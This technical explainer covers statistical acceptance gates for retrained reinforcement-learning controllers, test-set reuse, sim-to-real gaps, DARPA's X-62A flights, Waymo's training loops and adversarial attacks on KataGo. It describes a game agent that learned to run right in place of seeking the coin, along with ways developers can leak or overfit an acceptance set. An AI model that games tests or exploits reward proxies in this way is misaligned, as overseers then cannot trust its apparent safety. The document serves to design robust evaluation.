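That is the rule of three with one extra run. For 20 clean flights, a prior with almost no information lowers the limit only from 13.9% to 13.3%.

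A stronger prior greatly reduces the number of test runs needed. Suppose engineers are 90% sure before the test that an agent never fails in its operating domain, and they assume that otherwise it fails at least 1 time in 1,000. After 747 clean runs, they can be 95% sure that it never fails, while someone who started at 50% would need 2,943. If they had started at 95%, they wouldn't need to test at all, so most of their confidence comes from the prior. For a neural network, 90% confidence before testing seems hard to justify. The previous version's clean record is relevant, but it can't count in full after retraining. A mathematical proof that covers part of the operating domain would be a better reason for confidence.

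### Stopping early and testing on real robots

Some recent methods reduce the number of runs without relying on a strong prior. Sequential tests correct for repeated looks at the data, so a team can check results as they come in and stop once the answer is clear. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) develops such a test for comparing robot policies. The test can also use measures more informative than success or failure, which further reduces the number of trials. A gate that allows no failures can already stop early, because one failure is enough to reject the agent. An agent that fails 1% of the time would be rejected after about 100 runs on average, so the full 2,995 runs are needed mostly to approve good agents.

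For physical robots, *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines real trials with simulation to produce a confidence interval for average real-world performance. Roughly, a team runs some scenarios both in simulation and on the robot, measures the simulator's error, and uses it to correct a much larger set of simulated results. This can save a lot of work when the team wants to know whether a robot succeeds 80% or 90% of the time. For rare accidents, the number of real trials still limits what the team can conclude. If the simulator and the robot agree in all 200 paired trials, they could still disagree in up to 1.5% of scenarios, and a robot that never crashes in simulation could crash in all of those.

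## What repeated use does to the gate

The rule of three covers one frozen agent and one set of scenarios, but the loop sends each rejected agent back for retraining and then back to the gate. Suppose a team requires 2,995 clean runs, which gives an agent that fails in exactly 1 scenario in 1,000 a 5% chance of a false pass. If the team tries ten such agents, each on fresh scenarios, the chance that at least one gets through is:

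$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

Each of those tests is fair, but the team keeps going until an agent passes, so there are ten chances of a lucky pass instead of one. Repeated attempts mainly let through agents that are just over the limit. Much worse agents are still unlikely to pass. An agent that fails in 1 scenario in 500 has a 0.25% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one of ten such agents passes is about 2.5%.

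The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, splits the permitted error between the attempts. The chance of at least one false pass can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, so ten attempts at 0.5% each keep it at or below 5%. The number of clean runs rises to:

$$n = \frac{\ln(0.005)}{\ln(0.999)} \approx 5{,}296$$

The stricter gate also rejects more good agents. For an agent that fails in 1 scenario in 10,000, the chance of passing drops from 74% to 59%, unless the team runs a longer test that allows a few failures.

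A team that doesn't know how many attempts it will need can start with a permitted error of 2.5% and halve it for each new attempt, which keeps the total below 5%. The first attempt then requires 3,688 clean runs, and each later attempt requires about 693 more than the one before.

### How the acceptance set leaks

All of that assumes new scenarios for every attempt. A simulator can supply them, but recorded traffic and track tests are expensive, so a team may want to reuse the same acceptance set. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) warns that such reuse appears to invalidate the statistical guarantee.

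The set leaks into the next agent most directly when developers train on the failed scenarios. The invented motorway car failed 3 of its 500 acceptance scenarios. If the developers train on those three until the car has memorised them, and nothing else changes, it will pass all 500, but its true failure rate will still be about 0.6%. It would have only a 5% chance of passing 500 new scenarios without a failure.

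Scores give developers information about the held-out scenarios even if nobody sees them. Suppose each of the three failures depends on a different training setting with ten possible values, only one of which avoids the failure. Developers who learn only that the car failed may have to try all 1,000 combinations. If they also learn the number of failures, they can adjust one setting at a time and need at most 30 tries.

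Developers can also find out what kind of scenarios the set contains. If a colleague mentions that the lorries always merge from the left, the team can train the agent on exactly that. Drawing fresh scenarios from the same generator doesn't help, because the new lorries merge from the left too. The statistical bound remains correct for the generator's scenarios, where the agent does fail less often, but it may be of little use for predicting failures on a road where lorries merge from the right. AMLAS-RL therefore keeps the generation method secret too.

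### Counting what the developers could have built

A team can still reuse a test set safely if the developers learn very little from each attempt. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) describes a testing system for retrained models built on this principle. In one of its modes, developers learn only whether each model passed, and they stop using the test set once a model passes.

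In that mode, the developers could in principle list all their candidates before the first test. The second is whatever they would build after one failure, the third after two, and so on. The acceptance set affects only how far down the list they get. Ten attempts therefore means ten fixed candidates, so 5,296 clean runs are enough even though every candidate faces the same scenarios.

If the set stays in use after a pass, for instance to approve later updates, either answer can come back each time. The list becomes a tree with up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 branches, and the team has to split its 5% between all of them. More detailed feedback adds more branches. These are the clean runs needed to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence:

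| What the developers learn | Candidates to allow for | Clean runs |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt only | 1 | 2,995 |
| Ten attempts, set retired at the first pass | 10 | 5,296 |
| Ten attempts, set kept in use after a pass | 1,024 | 9,923 |
| Ten attempts, failures reported in ten bands, set retired at the first pass | 1.1 billion | 23,813 |

The number of test runs needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so a little feedback requires few extra runs. But a developer who sees the failed scenarios themselves could respond in practically unlimited ways, so counting candidates no longer gives a useful bound.

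Restricting feedback doesn't work without the correction. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated a developer who tried to exploit a reused test set of 100 cases. The original prediction model was already ideal, so none of the 50 modifications deserved approval. The gate tested each modification at an error rate of 10% and returned only its decision. In 75% of the simulations, it approved at least one inferior model. By the end, AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks cases, appeared to have improved by at least 0.02 on the test set, but the true AUC had dropped by 0.025 on average. The corrected procedures kept the error rate at 10%.

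Feng and colleagues also found a way to make the correction block fewer useful updates when teams keep updating a released model. When the gate approves an update, the error allowance from that test passes to later tests. In a simulation with up to 15 mostly useful updates, the gate approved an average of two with the plain Bonferroni correction and 5.5 with the best of the new procedures.

### The reusable holdout

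Developers often want a number, not just a verdict. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, describe a program called Thresholdout that stands between them and the held-out data. For a controller, it would work like this:

1. The developers ask for an average between 0 and 1, such as the share of scenarios in which version 4 fails.
2. The program calculates this average on the training scenarios and on the held-out ones.
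3. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 0.04 with a little random noise added, the program returns the training figure. The developers learn only that this figure is about right.
4. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out figure with noise added and takes one point off a budget.
5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics without revealing much about any one record. If replacing any single scenario would barely change the answers, developers can't use them to fit their agent to individual scenarios.

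Suppose the developers ask m questions and the budget is B. With probability at least 1 − β, every answer is within τ of the truth until the budget runs out, provided that the number of held-out scenarios is at least on the order of:

$$\frac{\ln(m/\beta)}{\tau^2}\cdot\min\left\{B,\ \sqrt{B\,\ln\!\left(\frac{\ln(m/\beta)}{\tau}\right)}\right\}$$

The developers can therefore ask a huge number of questions, as long as few of them reveal overfitting.

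Dwork and colleagues showed the danger with random data. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones, each with 10,000 attributes and a label chosen by coin toss, so no classifier could be right more than half the time. An analyst picked the 500 attributes that seemed most useful, checked them against the held-out set, and combined them into a classifier. Ordinary reuse of the held-out set gave an accuracy of over 63%, while Thresholdout gave a valid estimate.

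The experiment used looser settings than the proof requires. With the proof's constants, getting answers within 1 percentage point at 95% confidence takes about 100 million scenarios for ten questions and a budget of one. Even that accuracy wouldn't distinguish a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 1%. Thresholdout is more useful for development tests, where failures are common and developers need to know roughly how well a version is doing.

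### The Ladder

Competition organisers face a similar problem, because contestants submit entry after entry and see a public score each time. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, propose publishing a new score only when it is clearly better than the last published one:

1. Choose a step size η, such as 1 percentage point.
2. Calculate the new version's failure rate on the held-out scenarios.
3. If it is lower than the best published rate by more than η, round it to the nearest multiple of η and publish it.
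4. Otherwise, publish the old best again.

If the best published rate is 5%, a version that fails in 4.5% of scenarios leaves it unchanged, while one that fails in 3.8% lowers it to 4%. Since the published rate can improve only about 1/η times, it reveals little however many versions the developers submit. With n scenarios and t submissions, Blum and Hardt prove that:

$$P\left(\left|R_t - R^{*}_t\right| > \varepsilon + \eta\right) \leq \exp\left(-2\varepsilon^2 n + \left(\tfrac{1}{\eta}+2\right)\ln\tfrac{4t}{\eta} + 1\right)$$

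R_t is the published rate, R*_t is the true failure rate of the best version so far, and ε is an extra margin of error. By this formula, after 1,000 submissions, it takes about 43,000 scenarios to be 95% sure that the published rate is within 10 percentage points of the true rate, and about 48 million for 1 point. The guarantee also applies to the best version submitted, while a gate is meant to assess the current one.

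Blum and Hardt give a practical variant of the Ladder that sets its own step size. It compares the new version with the best so far, scenario by scenario, and publishes a new score only if the improvement exceeds the standard error of the difference. They tested it on an attack in which a contestant submits random answers to yes-or-no questions, keeps the sets that get more than half right, and combines them by majority vote. With ordinary scores, the combined entry appeared much better than chance, although it was no better than guessing on other questions. The Ladder removed most of this apparent advantage.

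The defence weakens if one contestant uses several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount of data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A company with three teams that share an acceptance set should therefore count their attempts together.

### Why reused benchmarks held up

Test-set reuse has done surprisingly little damage in ordinary machine learning, so these precautions can look excessive. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image recognition benchmarks studied intensively for almost a decade. Models did worse on the new images, but newer models lost less than older ones. If reuse had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most. Each percentage point gained on the old test set corresponded to more than one point on the new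 one. The paper attributes the drop to slightly harder images.

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) mentions that a similar check on MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, also found no overfitting. According to *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025), Roelofs and colleagues (2019) found little evidence of substantial overfitting in competitions on the website Kaggle. The 2025 paper itself analyzes automatic tuning of settings, where about 60% of runs showed no overfitting to the scores used for tuning and about 40% showed some.

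Blum and Hardt suggest one reason why repeated testing may cause little overfitting: a researcher who checks only whether a new model clearly beats the previous best is in effect following their Ladder algorithm. Similarity between models is another reason, because a hundred nearly identical models have far fewer chances to score well by luck than a hundred independent ones.

Neither reason offers much reassurance about a safety gate. An image classifier might get 10,000 of 50,000 test images wrong, and fitting it to ten of those would raise its accuracy by only 0.02 percentage points, but fitting the motorway car to three scenarios turns a rejection into a pass. The benchmarks also stayed reliable mainly for ranking models, whereas a gate has a fixed limit. If repeating the same data collection can produce a noticeably harder test, as it did for ImageNet, a controller that barely passes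 one acceptance set could fail the next even if it hasn't overfitted.

Test sets are also harder to exploit when there are many possible answers, as *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) shows for classification. With two classes, learning that an answer is wrong reveals the right one, but with 1,000 classes it leaves 999 possibilities. A controller can fall anywhere between these cases. If a car can only brake or carry on, developers can infer from a failure which it should have done, while a failed steering manoeuvre leaves many alternatives.

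### Training on failures and keeping a guarantee

The methods described so far protect the acceptance set by keeping the controller's failures on it out of training. The scenario approach, which the control engineers Marco Campi and Simone Garatti helped develop, lets a team train on some of those failures, but each one used raises the upper bound on the controller's probability of failure.

Suppose a team has 500 random scenarios and a controller that anyone could rebuild from three of them. The other 497 are almost as good as a fresh test, because they influenced the controller only by affecting which three the team picked. There are about 20.7 million ways to pick three scenarios from 500. If the controller passes the other 497, allowing separately for every possible choice, and for every number of scenarios the team might have picked, gives a 95% upper bound of 5.1% on the failure rate.

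*Compression, Generalization and Learning* (2023) gives a much smaller bound, 2.1% in this example, for methods with a property called preference. If such a method picks three scenarios from the 500, removing any or all of the others would not change which three it picks.

Most training algorithms don't have this property. Paccagnan, Campi and Garatti introduced Pick-to-Learn in 2023 as a way to give it to any of them. Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control*, adapt it to controllers:

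1. Draw N random scenarios, and start with a controller that has not used any of them and an empty training list.
2. Run the controller on every scenario that is not on the list.
3. If it passes them all, stop.
4. Otherwise, add the worst failure to the list, using a measure chosen in advance, such as the smallest gap between two cars.
5. Retrain the controller using only the scenarios on the list, and go back to step 2.

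Let k be the length of the list at the end and R the final controller's true failure rate. The theorem is:

$$P\left(R \leq \bar\varepsilon(k,\delta,N)\right) \geq 1-\delta$$

For k below N, the bound ε̄ is the value of ε that solves this equation, which is the form used in the published code:

$$\delta\cdot P(X \geq k+1) = N\varepsilon\cdot P(X = k), \qquad X \sim \mathrm{Binomial}(N,\varepsilon)$$

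If every scenario ends up on the list, the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing. With 500 scenarios and 95% confidence, it gives:

| Scenarios added to the training | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9% |
| 3 | 2.1% |
| 10 | 4.3% |

Suppose the team had run Pick-to-Learn on its 500 acceptance scenarios, starting from the car that failed three of them. If the retrained car passed all the rest after three scenarios were added to the training set, the team could use the theorem to claim a failure rate of at most 2.1%. Treating the clean result as an ordinary test would wrongly lower that bound to 0.6%.

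When fresh scenarios are easy to generate, a separate test is usually the better choice. To show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, Pick-to-Learn needs about 4,510 scenarios if it adds none to the training set and about 21,800 if it adds ten. A team with a fast simulator could instead train on ten failures and then test on 2,995 new scenarios. Pick-to-Learn is more useful when data are scarce, because no scenario has to be set aside for testing.

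Paccagnan and colleagues tested Pick-to-Learn on a simulated drone that has to reach a target in gusty wind while avoiding unsafe areas. Using only 50 sequences of gusts, it guaranteed a success rate above 64% on average, with 99.2% confidence. An established method, which first builds a guaranteed model of the drone's behaviour, guaranteed 38%. Neither figure would justify deployment, but the older method's is much lower because it is cautious at every step. They also used Pick-to-Learn on a neural network that steers two robots through a narrow opening. None of their examples uses a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, although the theorem allows any training method.

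A better formula won't reduce the number of scenarios needed much further. Paccagnan and Tirlea (2026), in *Preferent Compression Bounds Are Tight*, constructed a case in which the bound fails almost exactly as often as δ permits. To improve on the bound, a team would need to know something about its method beyond the preference property.

### Retraining loops that break the conditions

Pick-to-Learn resembles a retraining loop with a failure library, but its guarantee doesn't cover most such loops. The guarantee requires the N scenarios to be independent random draws from the conditions the controller will face. Scenarios from a guided search, which Dagdanov and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both used, don't meet this requirement. A team can still use them to train the starting controller, as long as it draws the N random scenarios separately.

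The final controller must depend only on the starting controller, the scenarios on the list and a training procedure fixed in advance. Developers routinely break this rule in ordinary work. If a developer doubles a penalty after watching recordings of the whole development set, every scenario in that set has influenced the controller, including the ones it passed. Variants of a failure are allowed if a program generates them from the listed scenarios alone.

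Developers also can't choose a failure to add because it looks easy to fix, or skip one because they think it was unavoidable. They have to rank failures by a fixed rule, though the rule can be simple. For the drone, Paccagnan and colleagues took the first failure in a fixed order. *Sample Compression Unleashed* (2024) points out that the original guarantee also requires the controller to pass every scenario that isn't on the list. Paccagnan and colleagues' extended version allows the team to stop earlier and add the remaining failures to k.

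A team that starts again with a different reward has used another attempt. Paccagnan and colleagues advise multiplying δ by the number of algorithms tried, which has little effect on the bound because it changes slowly with δ. This correction is enough if the team listed the algorithms in advance. If the team chose the second algorithm based on the first result, the choices branch as they do at a reused gate, and the team has to account for the alternatives it might have tried.

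The theorem also doesn't require the final controller to pass the scenarios on its own training list. The controller could still crash in a scenario the team already knows about, so the team has to rerun its failure library as well.

### Running the gate

For most controllers developed in simulation, a simple gate is easier to defend than any of these algorithms. It could work as follows:

1. Someone outside the development team keeps the scenarios and the generator. Renggli and colleagues separate the two roles in this way, with one team setting the requirements and supplying the test data while another submits models.
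2. Before the first attempt, that custodian writes down the acceptable failure rate, the confidence level, the number of failures allowed and the number of attempts. For ten attempts at a limit of 1 in 1,000, this could mean 5,296 clean runs per attempt.
3. The developers submit one frozen policy at a time. Every submission counts, including those from other teams and any that the developers withdraw after testing has begun.
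4. The custodian draws fresh scenarios for each attempt if possible. If not, the same set can serve until the first pass or the last permitted attempt, whichever comes first.
5. The developers hear only whether the policy passed. With a reused set, the arithmetic depends on this. With fresh draws, the custodian could release the failed scenarios without weakening the bound, but they would show the developers what the generator produces.
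6. Once a set is retired, it can go to the developers as development scenarios, as in Renggli and colleagues' system.

Before seeing any results, the custodian also has to write a rule for handling runs in which the simulator malfunctions. Otherwise, a team can eventually pass any test by dismissing its failures as software glitches.

When the attempts run out, a new acceptance set gives the next agent a fair test, but it doesn't cancel the risk the team has already taken. If every new set comes with another 5% allowance, ten sets bring the chance of a false pass back to 40%. The custodian can prevent this by halving the allowance for each new set, starting at 2.5%. A team that keeps failing will then face increasingly long tests, until building a better controller or narrowing the operating domain takes less work than trying the gate again.

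## Deployment conditions the held-out set does not contain

A custodian can follow that procedure fully and still draw all the scenarios from one simulator. New scenarios then differ only in ways the simulator can vary. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) mentions a game-playing agent that learned to run to the right through each level instead of collecting the coin it was meant to collect. The coin was always at the right-hand end of its training levels, so running right and seeking the coin earned the same reward. The agent could pass a million unseen levels from that generator, and the fault would appear only when someone put the coin elsewhere.

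A little arithmetic shows how much this can matter. Suppose a share u of real driving contains something that the simulator never produces, and the simulator is accurate for everything else. The real failure rate is then:

$$p_{\text{real}} = (1-u)\,p_{\text{sim}} + u\,p_{\text{new}}$$

Here p_sim is the failure rate in simulation and p_new is the failure rate in the missing situations. If u is 1% and a long record without failures puts p_sim below 0.1%, the real failure rate could still be as high as 1.1%. More runs without failures shrink only the first term, so the real rate could still be 1% however long the testing continued.

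### Where simulators go wrong

Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, distinguish the reality gap, which is the difference between the simulated and the real environment, from the performance gap, which is the difference in how well one policy does in each:

$$G_{\text{perf}}(\pi) = \left|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)\right|$$

The effect of a simulator's errors depends on whether the policy relies on them, so a crude simulator may do no harm and an excellent one with a single mistake can still mislead. Training makes such reliance more likely, because the policy can earn as much reward by exploiting a flaw in the tyre model that lets the car stop faster as it can by driving well.

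Some of the simulator's flaws are in its physics. Most robot simulators treat bodies as perfectly rigid and use simplified rules for contact and friction. They rarely model how the battery's voltage drops under load, so a real motor may deliver less force than the simulated one when the controller commands the most. Parts also heat up and wear out, so a simulator that matched the robot at first may no longer match it months later.

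Many simulators add independent random noise of a fixed size to every sensor reading. Averaging 100 such readings cuts the error to a tenth, so training will reward a controller for relying on the average. Real errors often persist from one reading to the next, as glare on a lens does, and averaging can't remove an error that all 100 readings share.

Delays can also cause trouble, because simulators often assume that motors respond at once. If a car travelling at 30 metres per second starts braking 0.2 seconds later than it did in simulation, it covers another 6 metres first, which is more than the 5-metre gap that the invented motorway car has to keep. *Learning Multi-Agent Task Assignment and Navigation in the Factory* (2026), which takes learned policies from simulation to real robots, counts differences in sensing and action delays as part of the reality gap and tests how well the policy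 tolerates them. Real robots may also have safety devices that the simulator leaves out, such as virtual walls, so the controller has never learned what to do when one interferes.

People are probably the hardest part to simulate. Simulated humans usually follow preset movements with a few basic reactions. Recorded traffic is more realistic, but recorded drivers can't respond to the car under test. If that car brakes earlier than the original car did, the recorded car behind drives into it. The tenfold rise in collisions in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* came from switching to another traffic model, and real drivers may resemble neither model.

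### Varying the simulator during training

The usual remedy is domain randomisation. At the start of each training episode, the program draws new simulator settings, such as mass, friction, sensor noise and delay, and the policy has to do well on average across them:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\left[J_{\xi}(\pi)\right]$$

ξ stands for one set of settings and p(ξ) for the distribution they come from. The aim, as *Learning When to Stop* (2026) describes it, is to make the range so broad that the real world falls somewhere inside it. The team then doesn't need to know the exact friction of a real floor. Aljalbout and colleagues credit the method with a part in some of the field's best results, including dexterous robot hands, four-legged walking and champion-level drone racing.

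Training on a broad range of conditions involves a trade-off. A car braking from 30 metres per second needs about 57 metres to stop on a road with a friction coefficient of 0.8, and about 153 metres at 0.3. If the controller can't tell which road it is on, it must either keep a long distance everywhere or crash on some slippery roads. Training maximises an average, so if slippery roads are rare in p(ξ), it may well produce a controller that crashes on them. Rapid motor adaptation reduces this problem by training a second network to infer the current conditions and pass its estimate to the policy. However, a car's motion provides little information about grip until the car brakes or turns fairly hard.

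Randomisation also leaves the simulator's basic assumptions in place. *World Models* (2026) points out that it varies the parameters of a fixed physics engine, whose structure may not match reality. If the engine treats a drone's frame as rigid, the frame will never flex in simulation, even if training covers a thousand different weights. The survey also mentions a proof that transfer to the real world can succeed if the training range covers reality well enough, but a team usually can't check that condition using the simulator alone.

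If the settings for the acceptance scenarios come from the same ranges as those for the training scenarios, passing the gate is no evidence that the controller is safe outside those ranges. The custodian can use wider ranges for the acceptance scenarios, or run some of them in a second simulator built on different physics. A second simulator helps only where its flaws differ from those of the first.

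### Measuring the gap

Aljalbout and colleagues describe two measurements that can help a team decide how far to trust its simulator. The first is the sim-to-real correlation coefficient. The team tests several policies in simulation and on the real robot, then calculates the ordinary correlation between the two sets of scores. A value close to 1 means that a policy that does better in simulation will usually do better in reality.

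The correlation between simulated and real failure rates is useful for choosing between versions, but a gate compares one version with a fixed limit. Suppose three policies fail in 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.3% of simulated runs, and in 1%, 2% and 3% of real ones. The correlation is 1, but every real failure rate is ten times the simulated one.

The second measurement, offline replay error, needs only a log. The team feeds the actions from a real run into the simulator and compares the simulated states with the recorded ones:

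$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{replay}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left\|s_t^{\text{sim}} - s_t^{\text{real}}\right\|^2$$

A large error between the simulator and the driving log is a clear warning, but a small error is evidence of accuracy only for the kind of driving in the log. A few thousand kilometres of calm motorway traffic give almost no evidence of how well the simulator models a skid.

### Moving onto real hardware

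Aljalbout and colleagues give a recipe for getting a policy out of simulation, and its last two steps are to test in the real environment and then adjust the simulator and retrain. When a failure could hurt someone, the real test has to come in stages. For the motorway car, they might look like this:

1. Run the frozen policy on the car's own computer and electronics, with simulated surroundings. This exposes many of the delays.
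2. Drive on a closed track with a safety driver, slowly at first.
3. Let a few cars operate in a small part of the operating domain, such as one stretch of motorway in dry weather.
4. Add cars, roads and weather in steps.

A robot is less sensitive to simulator errors at low speeds, which is a good reason to start slowly. But it also means that a clean safety record at 30 kilometres per hour is weak evidence that the robot will be safe at 120.

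The longer the next stage is relative to the last, the more harm a hidden fault could do. By the rule of three, t hours without a failure are compatible with up to 3/t failures per hour. If the next stage lasts twice as long, the team should be prepared for as many as 6 failures, and if it lasts ten times as long, for as many as 30.

When the car fails on the road, the developers first have to check whether the simulator reproduces the failure. If it does, they can add the scenario to the failure library. If the simulated car handles the scenario safely, the simulator is wrong, and the policy would learn nothing from practising the scenario there. Earlier results, including passes, may not hold once the simulator is repaired, so the team has to rerun the library and the development tests and put the policy through the gate again. A retrained policy also has to go back through the earlier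 stages, although it may get through them faster than its predecessor.

### Learned pilots in a real fighter jet

DARPA, the US military's research agency, took learned pilots through a sequence like this. Its Air Combat Evolution programme began in 2019 with simulated F-16s, and in August 2020 the winning agent in a competition beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that in December 2022, four teams flew their agents over several days on the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16, with a safety pilot on board. The opponents and weapons were still simulated, so a mistake in a dogfight couldn't cause a mid-air collision.

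DARPA skipped a planned intermediate stage with smaller aircraft, which saved a year or more. The flights had no major problems, but the results differed in some ways from the simulation, which the programme manager said was to be expected.

The programme made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, according to DefenseScoop (2024). Edwards Air Force Base, where the aircraft flew, reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over those flights. The agents began with defensive manoeuvres against a crewed F-16 and moved on to nose-to-nose passes, coming within 2,000 feet of it at 1,200 miles per hour. At that speed, 2,000 feet takes just over a second to cover, and a delay of a tenth of a second uses 176 feet. AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* reports that the safety pilots could switch the agents off but never had to.

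The record is impressive, but it covers a series of software versions. The team changed nearly 5,000 lines of code per flight on average, some of them perhaps in the software around the agents. Even if all 21 flights had used identical software, a clean record would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a takeover rate as high as 13% of flights. For a version that flew only once, the rate could be as high as 95%. The flights are stronger evidence that a team can revise such software quickly under a safety pilot's supervision than that the last version could fly without a safety pilot. As of April 2024, there was no way to certify an aircraft controlled by machine learning, according to Breaking Defense (2024).

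DARPA names the four teams (EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory) but doesn't specify how each trained its agent, so it is unclear how much of this is evidence about reinforcement learning.

### Waymo's two loops

Waymo runs the most extensive version of the loop on public roads. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes three components: the Driver, which controls the car; the Simulator; and the Critic, a system that evaluates driving. In the inner loop, reinforcement learning trains the Driver in simulation, with rewards and penalties for its actions. The outer loop starts on the road:

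1. The Critic flags poor driving in the logs of cars operating without a human driver.
2. Waymo generates a better way of handling each event and adds it to the training data.
3. The Simulator tests the improved Driver, and the Critic checks that the faults are gone.
4. Waymo releases the new Driver only after its safety process has found no unreasonable risk.

Of the two loops, Waymo mentions reinforcement learning only for the inner one. The second step of the outer loop seems more like the repair of the Super Mario agent, which learned from examples of successful play. A separate onboard layer checks every path the Driver proposes, and Waymo (2026) says it also uses reinforcement learning. That layer belongs with the runtime protection in the next section.

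Waymo also trains a second network for the car. Its large "teacher" model is too slow to drive, so a smaller "student" learns to imitate it. This is a form of retraining, and testing the teacher doesn't replace testing the student.

For the final decision, Waymo (2025) describes a steering committee and a safety board whose job is to keep the remaining risk in line with targets set in advance. This resembles the custodian's written rule, and setting the targets in advance makes them harder to relax after a disappointing result.

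By December 2025, Waymo's cars had driven well over 100 million miles without a human driver. The company reports fewer than a tenth as many crashes with serious injuries as human drivers have. This is much stronger evidence than any simulation could give, because the cars met real dangers as often as they occur on the road. Like the X-62A's record, though, Waymo's covers many versions, so it is more direct evidence for the company's way of producing and approving Drivers than for the latest one. The post also gives no figures for how many fixes failed in simulation or how many releases the safety process turned down, and without those an outsider can't judge how strict the process is.

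Waymo builds the Driver, the Simulator and the Critic from the same underlying model and presents this as a strength. Sharing a model probably does speed up development, but it could also give all three the same blind spot. If the model represents some kind of road user badly, the Driver may mishandle it, the Simulator may rarely generate it, and the Critic may not flag the mistake. Road logs can reveal such failures when they lead to a collision, which leaves traces that don't depend on the Critic. Near misses are harder to find because people can't watch millions of miles of logs.

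Waymo says that no amount of simulation or of driving with a test driver can replace fully driverless miles. When a test driver intervenes, nobody learns how the car would have handled the situation.

### Opponents who look for the weak spot

People, unlike the weather, change their behavior in response to a controller. If pedestrians learn that a driverless car always stops, some of them will step out in front of it, and its old test scenarios will no longer match the conditions it drives in. In the extreme case, an opponent studies the controller to beat it. Researchers have thoroughly tested retraining against such opponents in the board game Go.

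KataGo is a Go program that learned by playing against itself and plays far better than any human. In 2022, researchers found that an attacking program could lure it into forming a ring of stones, and that KataGo would not respond to the threat until the ring could not be saved. The attacker won 97% of its games against KataGo, but otherwise played so badly that amateurs could beat it.

KataGo's developer followed much the same loop. From December 2022, 0.08% of training games, and later a few tenths of a percent, started from positions that contained the attack. These positions were in effect a failure library, which grew as people found new ones. The retrained versions defended well against the original attacker. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then trained new attackers against these versions.

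They also ran the loop themselves for nine rounds. In each round, the defender played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, until its results against that attacker stopped improving. They then froze the defender and trained the attacker to beat it. Given a moderate amount of search, every defender learned to win more than 95% of its games against the attacker it had practised on. Each also generally did well against all the earlier attackers, so a team that tested the final defender only on its failure library would have passed it.

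In this table, "search" is the number of steps KataGo's look-ahead takes for each move. KataGo is already superhuman at 64.

| Defender | Attacker | Search | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Original | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, retrained | Updated | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, retrained further | Updated again | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, retrained further | Updated again | 65,536 | 56% |
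| Defender after nine rounds | Ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Defender after nine rounds | Newly trained | 512 | 81% |
| Defender after nine rounds | Newly trained | 4,096 | 4% |

The newly trained attacker had never played against the first eight retrained defenders, and its training took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the last defender. It used another version of the ring. People find the versions similar and about equally easy to defend against, but the network's skill at stopping one carried over poorly to the next. Another attacker beat the December 2023 version of KataGo in 91% of games with a completely different trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason.

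After retraining, the new attacker almost stopped winning when the defender searched eight times as much, whereas extra search did not protect the original KataGo in this way. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing, but finding new attacks to train on took 18 times as much as the defence did. They suspected at one point that KataGo's type of network was to blame, so they trained a strong program that used a vision transformer instead. It lost 78% of its games to an updated attacker.

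### From Go to roads and weather

None of these win rates can be read as a failure rate on the road. Let f(x) be the controller's probability of failure in scenario x, as before. Weather and ordinary traffic draw scenarios from some distribution D, while an opponent who can find and set up the worst scenario picks it every time:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[f(x)\right]}_{\text{weather}} \qquad\qquad \underbrace{\max_{x}\, f(x)}_{\text{ideal opponent}}$$

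If a controller always fails in one scenario in a billion and never in any other, its probability of failure is one in a billion when scenarios arise by chance and 1 when an adversary picks the worst one. The weather would almost never produce that scenario. Similarly, KataGo's weakness went unnoticed for years because ordinary opponents had no reason to build the rings of stones that exposed it.

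An attacker on the road also has far fewer opportunities than one in Go. Tseng and colleagues' attackers could query the defender's network as often as they liked, and the new attacker needed about 500 days of computing on one graphics processor before it won most of its games even against a defender with limited search. Nobody can practise that much against real cars, but someone who obtained a copy of the car's software could practise in simulation. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, also reproduced several of the attacks by hand. If all of a company's cars ran the same policy, they would all have the same weakness.

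The finding about learning carries over to other controllers better than the win rates do. KataGo trained on a great many examples of one kind of mistake and still didn't learn the general idea behind them. Like He, Shi and colleagues' retrained walking robots, a car trained on lorries merging in the wet could fall short in the same way, even with no opponent. A team can estimate how often the remaining failures will occur when the weather causes them, but that estimate is worth little against an adaptive opponent, who changes the frequencies.

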